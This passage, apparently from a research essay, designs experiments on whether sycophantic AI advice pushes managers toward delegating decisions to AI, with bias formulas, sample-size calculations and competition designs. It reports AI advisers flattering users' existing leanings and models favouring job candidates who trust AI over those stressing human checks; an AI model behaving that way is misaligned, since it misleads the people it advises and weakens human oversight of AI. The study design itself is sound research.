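Before receiving any advice, each manager would say whether she leans towards or against delegating to the AI, and how strongly. Wheeler and colleagues asked each person how much they trusted an AI agent, a human worker and a team of both with the same activity. Asking the managers similar questions would separate distrust of this software from a general dislike of handing work over. The researchers would then randomly assign managers to receive no advice, candid advice or advice from an ordinary AI.

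Let K be the average shift among keen principals compared with keen principals who got no advice, and R the same for reluctant principals. Positive numbers mean a shift towards delegation. Then

directional bias = (K + R)/2

amplification = (K − R)/2

If K is 0.30 and R is −0.10 standard deviations, the directional bias is (0.30 − 0.10)/2 = 0.10 and the amplification is (0.30 + 0.10)/2 = 0.20. The advice would have pushed both groups 0.10 towards delegation and moved each a further 0.20 in the direction it already leaned. In the small model, the bias estimate is b, and the amplification estimate is (g − 1) times the typical strength of a leaning.

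If "up" stands in for delegation, Conlon and Schwardmann's results for the ordinary chatbot give a K of −0.113 and an R of +0.103. The formulas then give a bias of −0.005 and an amplification of −0.108, each with a margin of error of about 0.03.

These formulas assume that keen and reluctant principals hold equally strong leanings. If the keen ones instead averaged 0.6 and the reluctant ones only −0.2, an adviser with a gain of 1.5 and no bias would move the keen group by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and the reluctant group by 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.10. These are the same shifts as in the example above, so the formula would give a bias of 0.10 even though the adviser has none. Researchers can avoid this error by recording the strength of each leaning and plotting the shifts against it. The slope of the line gives g − 1, and its height at a leaning of zero gives b.

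#### How many people it would take

Detecting a small bias requires a large experiment. The bias estimate, (K + R)/2, combines the average decisions from four cells: keen and reluctant principals, each with and without advice. If each cell has n people and their decisions have a standard deviation of 1, each average has a variance of 1/n, so K + R has a variance of 4/n. Halving K + R divides its variance by four, so the bias estimate has a variance of 1/n and a standard error of 1/√n.

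For an 80% chance of detecting a true bias at the 5% significance level, the bias has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). For a bias of 0.1,

0.1 = 2.8/√n, so n = (2.8/0.1)² = 784

That means about 784 people in each of the four cells, or 3,136 in total. Adding keen and reluctant groups who receive candid advice raises the total to 4,704. If only 30% of managers lean against delegation, the researchers would have to approach about 7,840 to find enough reluctant ones. That is more than the number of executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed in four countries.

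A study could use fewer managers if each made several decisions, as Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did. Researchers can also adjust for what people said they would do before receiving advice. In the donation experiment, initial preferences accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variation in final donations among people who received advice. A link that strong could substantially reduce the number of managers needed, but the group without advice would also have to state its initial preferences.

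In that experiment, people who talked to ChatGPT gave £4.60 less on average than people who got no advice, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment had about 140 people in each group, enough to reliably detect a difference of about £8 or more, so it could have missed a smaller effect.

#### What would count against each view

The claim that sycophancy amplifies what people already want would fail, even by the standard most favourable to it, if ordinary AI advice pushed keen and reluctant principals no further apart than candid advice did. A clear bias would refute the claim that it *only* amplifies. The claim that sycophancy favours delegation would fail, at least without competition, if no more principals delegated after ordinary advice than after candid advice. Researchers making that comparison would have to weight the groups to match the real mix of keen and reluctant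 principals. With K at 0.30 and R at −0.10, the average shift is 0.10 if the groups are equal in size, but 0.18 if 70% of principals are keen.

The candid adviser is the hardest part to build. If the researchers use another AI model, it may be biased towards AI, and if they write the advice themselves, they may include their own opinions. They could avoid this by using past cases with known outcomes, such as clinics that dropped human approval two years ago, and having independent experts agree on the evidence before anyone learns a manager's leaning. The two advisers should also give equally long and detailed answers, so that candour is the only important difference.

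Researchers could add a human colleague as a third adviser, to represent the advice that AI replaces, but participants might not believe the colleague is human. In the donation experiment, only 64% of the people who had chatted with a human believed afterwards that they had, even though the researchers had promised not to deceive them.

Small measurement errors could also change the result. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the wording of one task, about carbon offsets, had apparently led participants to answer the wrong way round. Three of their tasks also offered only two choices, so someone who already leaned towards one option couldn't show a stronger preference for it. When they instead measured how sure people were of their choices, the estimated narrowing of the gap between the two groups fell from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations. Signing a contract is also a yes-or-no choice, so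 researchers should record both whether the manager signs and how likely she thought she was to sign.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) covered another part of this design in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. They showed 121 people advice from three AI advisers on everyday moral dilemmas and asked which, if any, they would consult about new tasks, allow to draft a message, or allow to act for them. The share who chose none rose from 12% for consulting to 38% for acting. So an experiment that measured only whether managers liked or consulted the adviser could badly overstate their willingness to let AI decide.

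More surprisingly, in 40% of cases involving the original dilemmas, people preferred an adviser that reasoned from values they held but recommended the opposite of the decision those values favoured. The director might similarly welcome an adviser that shared her concern for patients and told her to refuse. But Park and colleagues inferred the favoured decision from a questionnaire about values, so participants may not have leaned that way themselves. All the tasks were also hypothetical.

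Experiments with real stakes are difficult to arrange. Most hospitals would refuse, with good reason, to let researchers randomise advice about night staffing. Advice about ordering supplies is safer to randomise, but a manager who would let software order supplies may not let it decide how many nurses work a shift. Researchers could run the experiment on several decisions with increasing stakes and see whether K and R change.

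Letting some managers choose whether to ask for advice would also help. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes a forecasting game in which participants act as city managers. In one part, participants see the recommendations automatically, and in another, they have to enter a code within a time limit to see a personal AI's advice. This design measures how far people follow advice separately from whether they bother to get it. Using it in the principal experiment would show whether reluctant managers skip the AI adviser, which surveys of executives haven't established.

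### Adding competition

Competition could lead more people to delegate on its own, or it could make flattery more effective at persuading them to. To tell these apart, an experiment would have to vary both competition and flattery. In one version, each participant's pay would depend only on her own results. In the other, participants would compete for the same customers. In both versions, some participants would get candid advice and others would use an ordinary AI adviser.

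| Share who delegate | Candid advice | Ordinary AI advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without rivals | 40% | 46% | 6 points |
| With rivals | 55% | 70% | 15 points |

In a hypothetical experiment, rivalry raises delegation by 15 points when advice is candid. Compared with candid advice, ordinary advice adds 6 points without rivals and 15 with them, so competition increases its effect by 9 points. If a real experiment found that ordinary advice had the same effect with and without rivals, competition would not be strengthening the effect of flattery, although it could still spread delegation on its own. If the experiment found the 9 extra points, sycophancy would favour delegation under competition even if it were neutral elsewhere.

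The experiment could use the setting from *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), in which participants acted as competing firms that set prices over many rounds. Some could hand pricing to a self-learning algorithm that tended to keep prices high, and others received its recommendations and could override them. People delegated more when they could override the algorithm. The hospital's supplier might therefore sell more contracts by letting the director take back control, so the experiment should also vary whether the director can do this.

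Prices were also lower with the algorithm than without it, although it was capable of keeping them high. So researchers can't assume they know in advance how delegation will affect a market.

A competition experiment would need far more people than the experiment on principals. The 9-point figure is a difference between two differences and is not halved as in the bias formula, so its variance is 4/n, where n is the number of people in each of the four cells. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take 4 × 784 = 3,136 people per cell, or 12,544 in total. It would take even more if people in the same market influence one another, because their decisions would not be independent. A more realistic experiment would look for an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, which takes about 350 people per cell before allowing for that influence.

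The design of the contest could also decide the result. If the researchers make human approval slow and laborious, those who keep it will lose and the experiment will seem to support Krueger, whereas Greenblatt's team B will do well if approval takes almost no time or effort. Researchers should therefore vary how much time and effort approval takes, using realistic values measured in organisations, for instance by timing how long a nurse takes to check a staffing plan.

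*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) used a contest that already matters to its participants, a trivia tournament in which 23 experienced players competed alongside AI systems. Teams picked two AI teammates before each round, and the lowest-scoring team chose first to keep the leaders from getting too far ahead. An experiment on selection would have to drop that rule and let early winners extend their lead.

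Nobody has data from this experiment yet, but economics laboratories already have the software and methods to run it. Its main weakness is its length, since an afternoon session can't reproduce ten years in which a hospital slowly loses patients while the nurses who know how to write a staffing plan retire.

### Evidence from real organisations

Field evidence could cover those years. For each decision, researchers would need to know whether the principal consulted AI, which way she leaned beforehand, what it told her, what she decided, and whether she later changed back. They would also need the same information about principals who did not consult AI.

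AI companies have records of the conversations. Wheeler and colleagues cite Chatterji and co-authors, who found that more than 70% of ChatGPT conversations were not about work. The companies could use the same sort of analysis to count requests for advice about delegation and classify whether the person sounded keen or reluctant. But they rarely see what happened next. The hospital knows whether it signed, and the software supplier's records show whether anyone switched off human approval and, if so, whether it was switched back on.

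Joining these records would require permission from all three and strong protection for patients and staff. An independent body should do the matching, because the AI company and the supplier both have a commercial interest in the answer. Hospitals that agreed to take part might be unusually confident about their use of AI.

Even complete records wouldn't show that the advice caused the decision, since a director's enthusiasm may explain both the leading question and the signature. Researchers would get better evidence if a developer released a less sycophantic model to some organisations a few months before others, because they could compare the organisations' decisions during the gap. If the new model was also more capable, or differed in how favourably it describes AI, researchers couldn't tell which change mattered. Ideally, the developer would randomly assign each organisation one of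 two versions of the same model, one of them instructed to challenge the user's leaning.

The view that sycophancy favours delegation would be in doubt if reluctant principals asked for advice as often as keen ones and the less sycophantic version left the number of delegations unchanged. If that version reduced delegations because fewer keen principals signed or more of them reversed their decision, the view that sycophancy only amplifies what people already want would no longer be reassuring, even if the models treated keen and reluctant principals equally.

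The records should also cover who becomes a principal. Mao and colleagues had seven models compare pairs of CVs that differed only in the candidate's attitude to AI. Every model preferred the candidate who trusted AI to the one who stressed checking its work and keeping humans in charge, by a net margin of 42 to 81 percentage points. Attitude mattered less when the candidates' qualifications differed. If hospitals used such models to shortlist directors, the mix of keen and reluctant principals could change before any of them asked for advice. An experiment on existing directors would not detect that change.

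The study would have to run for longer than a typical contract. A director who signs for three years may regret it after six months but be unable to leave, so a one-year study would count her as satisfied. The supplier's records could show her doubts sooner if she had quietly told the nurses to start approving the plans again.
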